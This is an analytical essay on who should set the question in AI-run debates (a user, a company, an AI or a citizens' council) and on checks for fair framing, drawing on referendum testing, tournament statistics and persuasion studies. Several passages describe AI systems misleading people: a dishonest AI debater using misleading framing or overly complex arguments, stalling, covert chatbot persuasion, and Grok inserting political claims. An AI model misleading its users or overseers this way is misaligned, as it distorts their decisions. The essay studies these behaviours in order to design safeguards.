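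William Riker studied people who win by restructuring a choice instead of persuading anyone, a skill he called heresthetic. One of his examples comes from the Roman Senate in AD 105. A consul had died, and nobody knew whether he had killed himself or his household had killed him. The senators disagreed about whether to acquit, banish or execute his freedmen (former slaves). Pliny the Younger wanted to acquit them. Acquittal had more support than either of the other options but probably not a majority, so it would have lost a vote against punishment in general. Pliny therefore insisted that the Senate count the three groups separately. The plan failed when the leader of those who wanted execution dropped his proposal and joined those who wanted banishment. Both men tried to change the result by changing the number of options, as an agenda-setter does by adding or removing a side.

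Dahl later made control of the agenda one of his criteria for democracy. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he argued that citizens must have the final say over which matters they decide. They can delegate that choice as long as they can take it back. By that standard, citizens could let an AI write the questions for a public debate if they could overrule it.

### Private questions and public ones

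These arguments don't all apply to personal decisions. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI service whether to move out of the town centre. Dahl's criterion is irrelevant, because the decision binds nobody else and other residents have no claim to a say in how the question is worded. Schattschneider's argument is about majorities, so it applies only loosely. The service could still change the shopkeeper's mind, though, by making the debate about rent instead of customers.

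Bachrach and Baratz's argument does apply if the service has something to gain. A company that earns money from property listings might leave out the option of staying and negotiating a lower rent. People already worry about this ordinary conflict of interest with estate agents and financial advisers. Riker's tactics are likewise a danger only if whoever sets the question wants a particular result.

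A question about banning cars is different because other people have to live with the answer. The number of people who hear the same debate also matters. If 10,000 residents consult one service before a local referendum and its standard wording sways 2% of them in the same direction, that is 200 votes. If they each write their own question, some will lean one way and some the other, so the slants may partly cancel out. That is one reason to let users set the question even on public issues, though it doesn't help each user reach a better view.

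### Users who ask one-sided questions

The shopkeeper knows things that the company and the AI don't, such as when the lease ends, how many regular customers come by car and what a good outcome would be. If a service rewrote the question as "Are town-centre shops in decline?", the debate might be better, but it wouldn't address what the shopkeeper had asked. Unlike a company, a user also has nothing to gain from a misleading question.

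The main objection to letting the user set the question is that people often mislead themselves by accident. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as nuclear energy and the health effects of caffeine, then wrote a search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned.

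People's search terms tended to lean toward what they already believed, but the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24. The share of terms that leaned at all ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. The correlation rose to 0.34 when another 713 people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had written the search to confirm a belief, so most of the bias was probably unintentional.

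Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned each person one of two opposite searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Across six topics and 1,658 people, beliefs after the search differed in the direction of the assigned term, by 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates and 1.39 for nuclear energy. In another experiment, 346 students in the Netherlands searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about the benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had read about the risks.

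A chatbot had similar effects. The researchers showed 774 people an answer that ChatGPT had given to one of two opposite queries. The answers mentioned the other side. For example, the one about caffeine's benefits warned that too much can cause insomnia. But these brief caveats evidently didn't substitute for an opponent, because people's beliefs about nuclear energy, gas prices and crime still differed by about half a standard deviation, depending on which answer they had read.

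One check suggests that debates should be less vulnerable to one-sided questions. The researchers told 251 people that they were looking at search results for caffeine's benefits, its risks or both, but showed all of them the same balanced page. The groups' beliefs didn't detectably differ, so the harm came from one-sided results rather than from what people were told the search was for. In a debate about whether nuclear energy is good, half the speeches are against it, so a user who leans either way should hear much the same evidence.

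But a question can be narrow without leaning towards an answer. If the shopkeeper asks, "Should I move to the retail park?", the debate will cover the retail park's advantages and disadvantages but probably not the option of selling online. *Questions as cognitive filters* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2025) models this formally. It treats a person's questions as a way of sorting possible outcomes into groups, where outcomes in the same group differ only in ways the person considers irrelevant.

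When two parties set a question together, it is safer to let each add to the other's concerns than to require them to agree on what matters. Suppose a traffic plan has four possible outcomes, because it may or may not clean the air and may or may not raise money. A resident who asks only about air sorts the outcomes into two groups, and a councillor who asks only about money sorts them into two different groups. If they keep every distinction that either of them makes, all four outcomes remain separate, but if they keep only the distinctions that both make, all four fall into one group and they have nothing left to discuss.

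Users don't seem to broaden their own questions very well. When Leung and Urminsky had 130 people search for information about caffeine, a second search didn't weaken the link between their original and final beliefs. With 431 others, they tested the effect of considering how the opposite search might have changed their view. When people did this before searching, the gap between those assigned to read about benefits and those assigned to read about risks fell from 1.67 points to 0.87.

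Changing the software was more promising. In another experiment, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. One version gave the most relevant answer, and the other gave a balanced answer with several perspectives. People rated the two as equally useful and relevant, but those who got the balanced answer ended up with a more positive view of ageing (an average rating of 3.98, compared with 3.40). This doesn't show that their view was more accurate. The company also has to decide what counts as balanced, so this approach reduces the influence of the user's bias by giving the company more control.

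### What a company could do quietly

Unlike an individual user, a company can see what thousands of people ask and which missing answers they complain about. It can also test several wordings, consult a doctor about a medical question, and give two neighbours the same options when they ask about the same plan. And it can correct a badly worded proposition for everyone.

The objection to letting the company set the question is that companies have commercial and political interests. An AI company would have a stake in a debate about whether to tax data centres, for instance, and could make the tax look extreme by leaving out a milder version. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, suggests that when Google publishes research on AI that helps democracy, it also makes AI look less risky and so weakens demands for regulation. This identifies a motive but doesn't show that Google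 acted on it.

At least one chatbot has clearly been used to push a political agenda. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. If that is true, the danger comes from individual employees as well as company policy. But this attempt was so clumsy that users noticed at once.

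Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler approach. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they switched some participants to a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

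Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a scale combining three questions, the covert argument did have a small effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

One reason is that the covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention. The mentions were also brief, with the sentences that named the policy totaling about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Even among people who received the covert arguments, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of the open conversation's.

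These results make it less likely that a company could shift public opinion much by slipping arguments into everyday chats. They are less reassuring about debates, because a user who asks for a debate has already started a conversation about the subject and will always read the proposition. A debate is closer to the open conversation, but it has an opponent, so a slanted question would probably move people much less than 21 points. The experiment can't give a figure for this, because Velez and colleagues varied the arguments and not the choice of question.

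After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert chatbot had encountered the topic of basic income, so the researchers added an economics story to the app's daily news and suggested economic topics on its home page. Over the next three weeks, the share rose to 60%. They estimate that reaching 60% would otherwise have taken 11 more weeks. It seems that a company can change what people discuss more easily than what they think, although there was no comparison group because everyone in the experiment got the new features.

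Users noticed the covert arguments to some extent. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other participants did and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues say that outside auditors could detect such arguments by comparing a chatbot's replies to the same prompts. A missing side would be harder to detect because there is no biased sentence. An auditor would need a separate list of the answers that an AI should have argued for.

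### An AI that writes the agenda

An AI can suggest answers to any question within seconds, including the shopkeeper's, which no expert panel will consider. It may also have information about how similar policies worked in other towns. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest that an AI could propose a plan that nobody in a discussion had thought of.

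A language model can quickly write new questions from examples. For *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues wrote 152 questions about British politics, most of them in the form "Should we...?" or "Should the government...?". They showed samples of ten to a language model, which wrote new ones until they had 3,500. But many of these were similar. One group contained 25 questions about food taxes, including whether to tax junk food and whether to remove all tax on groceries. The model is old, and current ones would probably produce more variety if asked.

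Some of the objections to letting the AI set the question apply to any AI debater. Models have leanings of their own, miss positions that people come up with, and may choose sides to suit the judge. An AI is also not independent of the company that trained it. If that company has the AI set the question, the company's interests can still affect the result, but no employee has to take responsibility for any particular choice. A service could avoid this by using another company's model, though that company would have interests too.

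An AI can also influence the questions that follow. If it answers the resident by describing how much quieter the streets would be without cars, the resident will probably ask about noise next and may never get to cost. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which a person checks a single AI's claim. It proposes making some of the checks random, with odds fixed in advance.

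One of their examples is a conference timetable that the AI says has no clashes. Suppose the timetable must meet 20 requirements and fails one. One random check has a 5% chance of finding the failure, and ten different random checks have a 50% chance. Because the checks are random, the AI can't reduce those odds by drawing the person's attention elsewhere.

This works for a timetable because the claim is definitely true or false and the list of requirements is complete. Neither is true of a question like "What should the town do about traffic?" A service could still make the debaters answer a few follow-up questions, drawn at random from a standard list that included cost, fairness and alternatives. Someone would have to write that list, but it would at least be the same whichever answer the AI preferred. Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only in simulations where a second AI stood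 in for the person, so it isn't clear how well people would carry out the checks.

### Questions chosen by citizens

For a public issue, Dahl's criterion gives a reason to involve citizens. One way is a citizens' assembly, in which organisers select people by lot to study a subject and make recommendations. But the members usually don't choose the subject. In 2019, the French government convened 150 people to discuss climate policy and asked them how to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They had wide freedom to choose the measures, but the question presupposed the target.

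In 2019, the parliament of the German-speaking community in eastern Belgium set up a permanent citizens' council, which chooses the topics for separate citizens' assemblies. Organisers draw the council's 24 members by lot from past assembly participants, and each member serves for 18 months. Residents can also propose a topic if they collect 100 signatures. Topics have included affordable housing and working conditions in nursing care. Parliament has to debate an assembly's recommendations and give its reasons if it rejects them.

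A council like this has a better claim than a company to decide what the public should debate, because its members have no product to sell, have no election to win and serve only briefly. But it is slow. The Belgian council has chosen about one topic a year for a community of fewer than 80,000 people, whereas an AI service might get thousands of different questions in an hour. In a more extreme example from Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper, a public consultation on how to allocate donated kidneys in the United States took 20 years, though doctors and patients widely praised the resulting system.

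An outside body could also be influenced by the people it is supposed to be independent of. Tessler and colleagues note that well-resourced groups can dominate public consultations because they have more time, coordinate better and know more about the process. Selecting members by lot helps, but the members still depend on staff who draft shortlists and invite experts. If one body chose the propositions for millions of AI debates, political parties and companies would have a strong incentive to influence those staff.

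Research on AI in citizens' assemblies shows that the choice of question can easily stay with the organisers. The Habermas Machine, an AI system developed at Google DeepMind, reads people's opinions and writes a statement that the whole group might accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. In the experiment comparing it with human mediators, which involved 439 people, participants preferred the AI's statements 56% of the time. As in the 2022 study by Bakker and colleagues, a model wrote the questions from human examples, and the researchers then removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments, leaving about 5,500.

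Palomo Hernández argues that this put the AI in charge of the political agenda. That seems too strong, since people wrote the first examples and decided which questions to keep. It would be more accurate to say that the researchers set the agenda and had an AI draft it. In the 2022 study, researchers removed 578 of the 3,500 questions because they might have drawn out extremist views or discriminatory language. This filter is also a mild case of what Bachrach and Baratz described. It protected the participants, but it probably affected some subjects, such as immigration, more than others.

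The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly, in which 200 people chosen to represent the British population discussed nine questions over three weeks. The questions were on topics that earlier participants had rated as highly important. That gave the public some indirect influence, although the researchers and their model had supplied the topics to be rated. The nine questions covered Brexit, prisons and the value of the internet, among other topics, but not housing or the health service.

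The choice of question mattered because some opinions changed. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that bias in the AI's statements caused these shifts. But a government that wanted to relax its asylum policy could have commissioned an honest assembly on that question and reported the new majority. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues left open who should be responsible for deploying such a system, and suggested that similar tools could help the public set the agenda for future assemblies.

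### Dividing the job

None of the four candidates has to do the whole job. These are some ways to split it:

| Who does what | What this fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks, and the debaters choose their own answers | The user doesn't need to know the options | Debaters may choose answers that please the user |
| The user asks, an AI lists the answers, and the user can add a side | The user can put back an answer that the AI missed | Neither may think of the best answer |
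| The user drafts a proposal and hears from people for and against it | The user can improve the proposal after hearing objections | The user may settle for whatever is popular |
| A public body writes the question, and a company runs the debate | The company can't choose a question that suits it | The body can cover only a few issues |

When people can answer in their own words, a narrow question does less harm. One of the questions in the 2022 study was "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" Of the three people who answered, one said yes and two were mostly happy with the current limits, though one of those two wanted lower limits in built-up areas and better enforcement. The AI wrote a group statement that supported keeping the current limits, with stricter enforcement near schools and more education about fast driving. The question offered only yes and no, but the group ended up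 with a different answer because nobody had to defend either one.

The example also shows a drawback. The person who wanted lower limits got a statement that rejected lower limits and reflected that person's reasons only by mentioning pollution and fuel efficiency. In a debate, that person's view would have had its own advocate. Debaters who choose their own answers might do better on both counts, as long as at least one must disagree with the user.

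Letting the user add a side is an easy safeguard, and it suits the shopkeeper, who might know of an empty shop two streets away. It will probably help less on public issues. Survey respondents rarely volunteer an answer that isn't on the list, and people who can choose their own AI debaters tend to pick more that agree with them. So it would make sense to let users add sides but not remove existing ones. Even then, a user might add a weak side to make a favourite look better, though they have little reason to do this when nobody else is listening.

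Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues have tested a teaching tool in which the user drafts a policy. The tool is also called Agora, but it is separate from the open-source debate project. An AI predicts how strongly each of 90 people, whom an AI had interviewed earlier, would support the policy. The user can then play recordings of these people explaining their views, revise the policy, and see how the predictions change.

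In a trial with 44 students, one group had the full tool and the other saw only the overall level of predicted support. Students who could hear the recordings said they understood other perspectives better, and their proposals acknowledged more points of view. But the researchers had chosen both topics, the minimum wage and whether companies should hire domestic applicants first, and offered a $50 bonus for the proposals with the most predicted support. A tool that rewards popularity could lead a resident to drop a congestion charge that few people like yet, even if the evidence for it is strong. The predictions matched the interviewees' stated views on the original policies 82% of the time, so some of the opposition users see may not be real.

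For public issues, the most promising division of roles is probably for a citizens' council to approve a proposition and a list of sides for each major question, such as the subject of an upcoming referendum. Every AI service could use the same list, and users could add to it. This would prevent a company from choosing the options in its own interest, and it would reserve the slow process of council approval for the questions with the highest stakes. But a mistake by the council would affect every service's users, whereas competing services might make different mistakes. The council would have to be willing to change its list when users kept adding the same missing answer.

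## Which procedures keep the framing fair?

Whoever sets the question, whether a citizens' council or a company, needs a way to tell a fair question from an unfair one. No wording is neutral in every respect. "Should the town ban cars from the centre?" names only one option and uses a harsh verb for it. "Should the town ban cars or keep letting them in?" names two, but implies there are no others. "Limit" sounds milder than "ban", but it describes a different policy.

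The polling company Ipsos tested the question for Scotland's 2014 referendum. Murray, writing about that work in *How much does the referendum question matter?*, points out that researchers can learn whether voters think a question is neutral, but not whether it is. They could give different wordings to large groups and compare the results, but each wording might be slanted in its own way, so nobody would know which result was the true one.

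There are still at least three standards that a service could try to meet, and a bad question can pass any of them:

| Standard | How to check it | How an unfair question could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text: the words don't push people toward an answer | Ask people on each side whether the question seems slanted | It offers the ban and the car park in plain words and leaves out the congestion charge |
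| Stable verdict: rewording doesn't change which side wins | Give similar groups different wordings | Every wording leaves out the charge |
| Accepted framing: all sides agree to the question beforehand | Ask each side | Nobody asked the people who want a charge |

A single user probably cares most about a stable verdict, because a conclusion that depends on which verb the question uses isn't much use. In a public vote, it matters more that people accept the framing. The Scottish Government's *'Your Scotland, Your Referendum'* (2012) records that some people wanted a question all parties could accept, so that the losers couldn't dispute the result.

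### The questions for Scotland and the EU

In the United Kingdom, the independent Electoral Commission has to report on whether voters can understand any question in a referendum bill. It interviews voters, consults experts in plain language and accessibility, and asks parties and campaigners for their views. Under its guidelines, a question should not mislead voters or encourage them to favour one answer. The Commission only advises, and politicians make the final decision.

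The Scottish Government first proposed asking "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" According to Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence*, researchers interviewed 203 people in depth and held ten focus groups with another 62. Participants understood the question and could answer it as they intended, but both supporters and opponents of independence thought "Do you agree" leaned toward yes. They expected this to affect only very undecided voters. The Electoral Commission recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?", and the Scottish Government accepted it.

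A poll suggests that naming the alternative to independence mattered more. *Electoral Commission rejects SNP's biased referendum question* (Ashcroft, 2013) reports that support for independence was 41% with the government's original question, 39% when the question said "agree or disagree", and 33% when it asked whether Scotland should become independent or "remain part of the United Kingdom". Independence lost under all three wordings, but the margin grew from 18 points with the first to 34 with the last. The last wording changed several words at once, so the poll can't show how much of the fall came from naming the alternative. The final referendum question still named only independence.

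Testing also can't make a vague proposal precise. The University of Edinburgh's *A Question of Fairness?* argues that even the Commission could not write an unambiguous question about independence, because the word leaves so much open. A debate service can more easily write a clear question about a car ban, because it can state the hours and the exemptions.

The question about the European Union changed twice. In a 2013 bill, the question was whether voters thought "that the United Kingdom should be a member of the European Union". The Commission found that a few people didn't know whether the country was already a member, as the New Statesman (2013) reported. It suggested two alternatives, and in 2015 the government chose the shorter one: "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?" The answers were "yes" and "no".

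The Electoral Commission (2015) then tested that question in five focus groups and 89 interviews and recommended adding "or leave the European Union?" The answers became "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union". It recommended the change because the shorter question mentioned only one outcome and "yes" meant keeping things as they were. The Commission didn't consider the shorter question significantly leading, but was more worried that people who wanted to leave would think it biased and reject the result if they lost.

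In *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions*, Renwick and Hazell agree that the government should have followed this advice, but they doubt that the new question was better, because "Leave" works well in a campaign slogan and "Remain" doesn't. The campaign to stay had called itself Britain Stronger in Europe. They suggest that the Commission should have consulted marketing experts. An AI debate could have a similar problem if the service labelled the debaters with their answers, since "Free the streets" is catchier than "Keep the current rules".

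Renwick and Hazell also describe how one side influenced the Commission. Many members of the public sent comments that resembled the official submission from UKIP, a party that wanted to leave the EU. The Labour Party, which wanted to stay, sent no submission. The Commission said it didn't treat the comments as representative of public opinion, but it did give them weight. A debate service that rewrote its questions in response to complaints would be open to the same tactic.

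Experts don't agree whether to name both options. Of 264 national referendums that Renwick and Hazell counted in democracies since 1990, all but six asked a yes/no question. The *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums*, from the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, allows only yes, no or a blank vote as answers. The 2016 ballot would break that rule. The code also forbids questions that suggest an answer by mentioning the expected consequences, which would exclude "Should the town ban cars to clean its air?"

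A service could borrow two of the Electoral Commission's practices. In a report for Wales, the Commission treated the introduction, the question and the possible answers as a single thing to test. For an AI debate, that would include the text above the proposition and the words on the buttons. The Commission also wants to retest questions before they are reused. Its representative Andy O'Neill, discussing a possible second Scottish referendum, said the context could have changed, The Herald reported. Similarly, a question about a car ban could seem neutral one year and loaded the next if a campaign had made "ban" an insult.

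### How often experts set a lopsided motion

Debating tournaments have a stricter test, because every motion (proposition) produces winners and losers. The World Universities Debating Championship's manual (WUDC, 2023) gives organisers a checklist. Both sides should be equally able to win, and the teams that speak later should have enough good arguments left to make. The motion shouldn't need specialist knowledge, and the side proposing it shouldn't have to spend too long defining it.

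Even when both sides have the same number of arguments, organisers have to consider whether one side's best argument is much harder to answer than the other's. They should also check that the motion is balanced at every level of skill, since one that is fair for beginners can favour one side when experts debate it. For the same reason, an AI service might need to recheck its propositions whenever it switches to a stronger model.

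Even experts who follow such advice often write uneven motions. In the world championship's format, two teams support the motion, two oppose it, and the judges give them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so teams on both sides of an even motion should average 1.5. WUDC 2023's *Motion Statistics* cover nine motions in the preliminary rounds, with 64 debates on each. If the motions were even, the supporting teams would average between 1.34 and 1.66 about 95% of the time. Their average was below that range on four of the nine motions and above it on none. On the most lopsided motion, that friendlier ties with China are in Taiwan's interests, supporting teams averaged 1.08 points and opposing teams averaged 1.92.

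Chance alone would put fewer than one motion in nine outside the range. The proposing side did worse in these four cases, which fits the earlier point that a specific proposal is easier to attack than to defend. But on three of the other motions, the proposing side had a small advantage that could have been chance, so opposing isn't always easier.

Some tournaments let teams reject motions. At the 2018 Australasian championships, teams could choose from three motions in each round and veto one. Australs 2018's *Motion Statistics* use a test that Tabbycat's *Standings Rules* explain. Tabbycat, a program for running tournaments, starts from the assumption that both sides win equally often, then calculates how surprising the actual results would be. For *a* wins on one side and *b* on the other, the statistic is:

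χ² = (*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*)

If a motion were balanced, the statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance about 5% of the time. On a motion to ban women over 50 from having IVF, the side in favour won two debates and the side against won nine. The statistic is 49/11, or about 4.5, so the software flagged the motion as imbalanced at the 5% level.

Out of 24 preliminary motions, the test flagged three at that level or a stricter one, and five had too few debates to judge. Seven more are labelled "imbalanced at 50% level", which is very weak evidence of bias, because a fair motion would produce a gap that large up to half the time. The software also applied the test to vetoes and flagged 11 motions.

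Vetoes were a poor guide to which side would win. The three motions with lopsided results had these figures:

| Motion | Vetoes by the side in favour | Vetoes by the side against | Wins for | Wins against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace progressive income tax with a progressive form of zakat, an Islamic levy | 9 | 16 | 3 | 13 |
| Disney should return to darker films | 12 | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Ban IVF for women over 50 | 24 | 7 | 2 | 9 |

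The IVF motion was the only one where the side that vetoed more often also lost more often. On the other two, the side that vetoed more often won most of the debates. Teams that debated a motion had chosen not to veto it, so they may have had unusually good arguments. Still, a service that asks its AI debaters whether a question is fair to them shouldn't rely on their answers alone.

A debate service can run a proposition far more often than a tournament can. With 16 debates, the test flags a split of 12 to 4 but not 11 to 5. With 1,000, it flags 532 to 468.

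However, an even win rate is the wrong goal for most user-facing debates. A tournament needs both sides to have a chance, but a user who asks whether smoking causes cancer should see one side lose nearly every time. The service needs to tell whether an imbalance comes from the evidence or the question, which it could do by comparing wordings. If the debater for the car ban loses 80% of debates under every wording, the evidence or the judge probably favours the other side. If that debater loses 80% under "ban cars" but 45% under "open the streets to pedestrians", the wording is probably the cause.

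### Getting opponents to agree on the question

Wikipedia's editors settle many disputes by opening a request for comment, in which anyone can give an opinion on a question about an article. Under Wikipedia's guidance, the question should be neutral and brief. Editors who can't describe the dispute neutrally should ask someone else to write the question, and they can put their own arguments in a separate comment underneath. Anyone who finds the wording biased can ask for a change or post an alternative below it.

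Keeping the question brief takes almost no effort and separates it from the arguments. A user who typed "Cars are ruining the centre, so should we ban them?" could see the question above the debate and the complaint about cars below it, as one of the arguments. But a brief question has little room for exceptions or a fifth option, so requiring brevity may favour simple proposals.

Deliberative polls do more to get a framing that people accept. The political scientist James Fishkin developed them to find out what the public would think if it had time to learn about an issue. Organisers poll a random sample of people, send them briefing material, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then poll them again. Before the first poll, an advisory committee of people with opposing views checks the briefing material for accuracy and balance.

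For the town, the committee might include a shopkeeper, a cyclist, a disabled resident and a bus company. Each has a reason to complain if the briefing leaves out a policy they favour, so the committee could catch a missing option that people who saw only the question would not notice. But the members could also agree on a question that suits them and not others, much as the two governments did when they left further devolution out of Scotland's referendum. Assembling such a committee takes too long for a single user's question, but a service could ask AI agents to play these roles. The agents would have no real stake in the answer, so their agreement would be worth less.

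### Letting the debaters attack the question

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debates with people standing in for advanced AI. One person gave the right answer to a physics puzzle, another defended a wrong one, and a judge had to decide who was right. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues' 2020 report on the work, *Writeup*, describes a problem much like a badly chosen proposition. The dishonest debater would break the puzzle down in the wrong way, then make true statements that led to the wrong answer within that framework. If the honest debater spent the debate attacking this argument, the judge might never hear a better one. The team therefore had both debaters present their own cases at the same time before criticising each other's.

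Later in 2020, the team added a rule that the debate should be about which answer is better, rather than whether a claim is true. A debater could also make it a separate topic which answer is better given the questions and answers so far. This would let an honest debater explain why a set of true statements was misleading.

The rule may not expose a bad question. Suppose the debate is between a car ban and a car park. If the debater for the car park says, truthfully, that the site is cheap, its opponent can reply that a cheap car park would still bring more cars into the centre. The rule helps in that exchange, but it gives neither debater a reason to mention the congestion charge, which the question leaves out.

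Debaters who choose their own answers could reply "neither", and under this rule the judge could prefer that answer to "a car park". So the rule can help debaters expose a bad question, but only if objecting to the question counts as an answer.

One reader of the report suggested that some debates never end because the question uses a vaguely defined word, as in "Are viruses alive?" The best response may be to understand the complications and drop the question. This works less well for practical decisions, because someone who decides that "right" is too vague still has to choose between two actions.

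Another reader passed on an idea from the researcher Scott Garrabrant for turning a yes/no question into an open one. For example, the user asks the debater, "Should I have whatever you think I should have for dinner?" For the town, the question would be "Should the town do whatever you think it should do about traffic?" One member of the team doubted that this would work for the user's own question, because its meaning has to come from how the user would explain it, and the user doesn't yet know what the debater thinks.

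Two of the team's other methods could be more useful to a debate service. In the first, the team built a case for the wrong answer before using a question. For several puzzles, this showed that the question was underspecified and that someone could reasonably defend a different answer. A service could do the same with the car ban by having an AI look for readings that make "yes" right and readings that make "no" right. If "ban" could mean Saturdays only, the AI should find this quickly.

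The second was cross-examination, in which each debater can question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has happened since. Suppose the debater for the ban describes it as Saturday-only when discussing shops and full-time when discussing air quality. Its opponent can ask a copy from the opening speech which days the ban covers, and quote the answer. AI debaters are easy to copy, unlike people, and this questioning would largely prevent the two sides from debating different policies.

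The team tried its rules mostly in debates among its own members and contractors, and only on puzzles with a right answer. It wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, but the report gives no figures showing the rules achieved this. The team later found that a dishonest debater could also win with an argument so long and complicated that nobody could find the mistake.

### Company tests with slanted prompts

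AI companies also test whether their own models treat political opponents alike. In October 2025, OpenAI described a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had five prompts, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI grader checked whether the model gave its own political opinion, covered one side more fully, or dismissed the user's view, among other things. The models stayed close to neutral on mild prompts and drifted further from neutral on emotionally charged ones.

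Anthropic published a different test in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair set the same task from opposite political positions, such as arguing for one party's health policy and then for the other's. An AI grader judged whether the two responses were equally helpful and thorough. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Llama 4 66%. Companies have since replaced these models, so the method is more useful than the scores.

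Anthropic's test suits a debate better because it measures whether one model can make equally good cases for two assigned sides. A service could run it on every proposition by having a grader compare the opening speeches. OpenAI's test is more relevant to the AI that turns a user's loaded question into a proposition.

Neither test would detect a missing side. Both arrange opinions between two political poles, so a model could score perfectly without ever mentioning a third position. The companies also chose the topics and wrote the prompts for their own tests. An outside body could write the prompts instead and include questions with three or more answers.

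### Five checks for the car-ban debate

A service that runs the debate about cars could add these checks:

| Check | What it would catch | Cost | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the debate with the proposition reversed | The effect of words such as "ban", and of having to say "yes" | A second debate | In polls and on AI models answering alone, but apparently not with users judging debates |
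| Allow "neither" as a verdict | Two sides that are both wrong | Some users will choose it to avoid a hard decision | Similar options in surveys and with AI judges |
| Let debaters challenge the question | Vague words and false assumptions | Time, including time lost to pointless challenges | Related methods in practice debates between people |
| Show the rejected options | Missing answers that the service knew about | Space on the screen | Only proposed for AI debates |
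| Log who worded the question | A slant that recurs across many debates | Storage, and a risk to users' privacy | Only proposed for AI debates, although referendum bodies publish similar records |

For the reversed debate, half of the residents could judge "Should the town ban cars from the centre?" and the other half "Should the town keep letting cars into the centre?" Suppose 48% of the first group and 60% of the second say yes, so that 48% and 40% favour a ban. The average is 44%, and the 8-point gap is a rough estimate of how much the wording mattered. The service would need about 300 people in each group to distinguish a gap of that size from chance.

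That rules out the method for the shopkeeper's private question about moving. The service could instead run both versions in the background with an AI judge and warn the user if the verdict changed. Since adding "not" can reverse a model's answer even without a debate, some of these warnings would be false alarms. Having the judge state its conclusion in its own words should reduce them. Reversing the question also doesn't help bring up the congestion charge, which neither version mentions.

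The debate between the ban and the car park needs both a "neither" button and an "I can't tell" button, because a resident who rejects both policies is in a different position from one who is undecided. The debate about whether to ban cars needs only "I can't tell", since one of its two answers must be right. If a fifth of residents chose "neither", the service should look for a missing policy, and if that many chose "I can't tell", it should look for better evidence. A low count for "neither" is only weak evidence that no policy is missing, since a user who has never heard of a congestion charge may choose the ban.

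Challenges to the question need tighter rules, because a losing debater has a reason to complain. In one debate that Barnes and colleagues describe, the dishonest debater stalled by pretending not to understand a question about icebergs. In debating tournaments, the side opposing a motion may challenge an unreasonable definition, but judges tend to dislike challenges to one that is merely inconvenient.

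The simplest solution may be to ask the AIs for challenges to the framing before assigning sides. An AI that doesn't yet know whether it will defend the ban has no reason to hide a flaw that would help its side. A third AI, or the user, could then rule on each challenge. The OpenAI team gave a similar role in its puzzles to a person who explained what the question meant without seeing the debate. During the debate, the service could allow each side one challenge and, if the challenge failed, deduct the time it took from that side's next speech.

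If a congestion charge didn't make the final list, the service could print a line under the proposition: "Not debated: congestion charge, night deliveries, leaving the streets alone." Survey respondents are far more likely to choose an answer they can see, so even this line might change some verdicts. The service should explain why each option is missing, because residents could otherwise assume that experts had rejected the charge when there was just no room for a third debater. A button next to each option could start another debate. These measures don't help with answers that the service never identified.

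The log should record the user's original words, the final proposition, every change and who or what made it, and the answers the service considered but left out. From the log of a single debate, a resident could at least learn whether "free the centre from cars" was a neighbour's phrase or the company's. Across 10,000 debates, an auditor could see that the software had considered a congestion charge in most of them and dropped it in nearly all. The shopkeeper's log might mention a lease and a struggling business, so the service should publish totals and keep individual logs private. A company could still hide its motives by recording a respectable reason for every omission, and an auditor would have to compare those reasons across topics to notice that they always favoured the same side.
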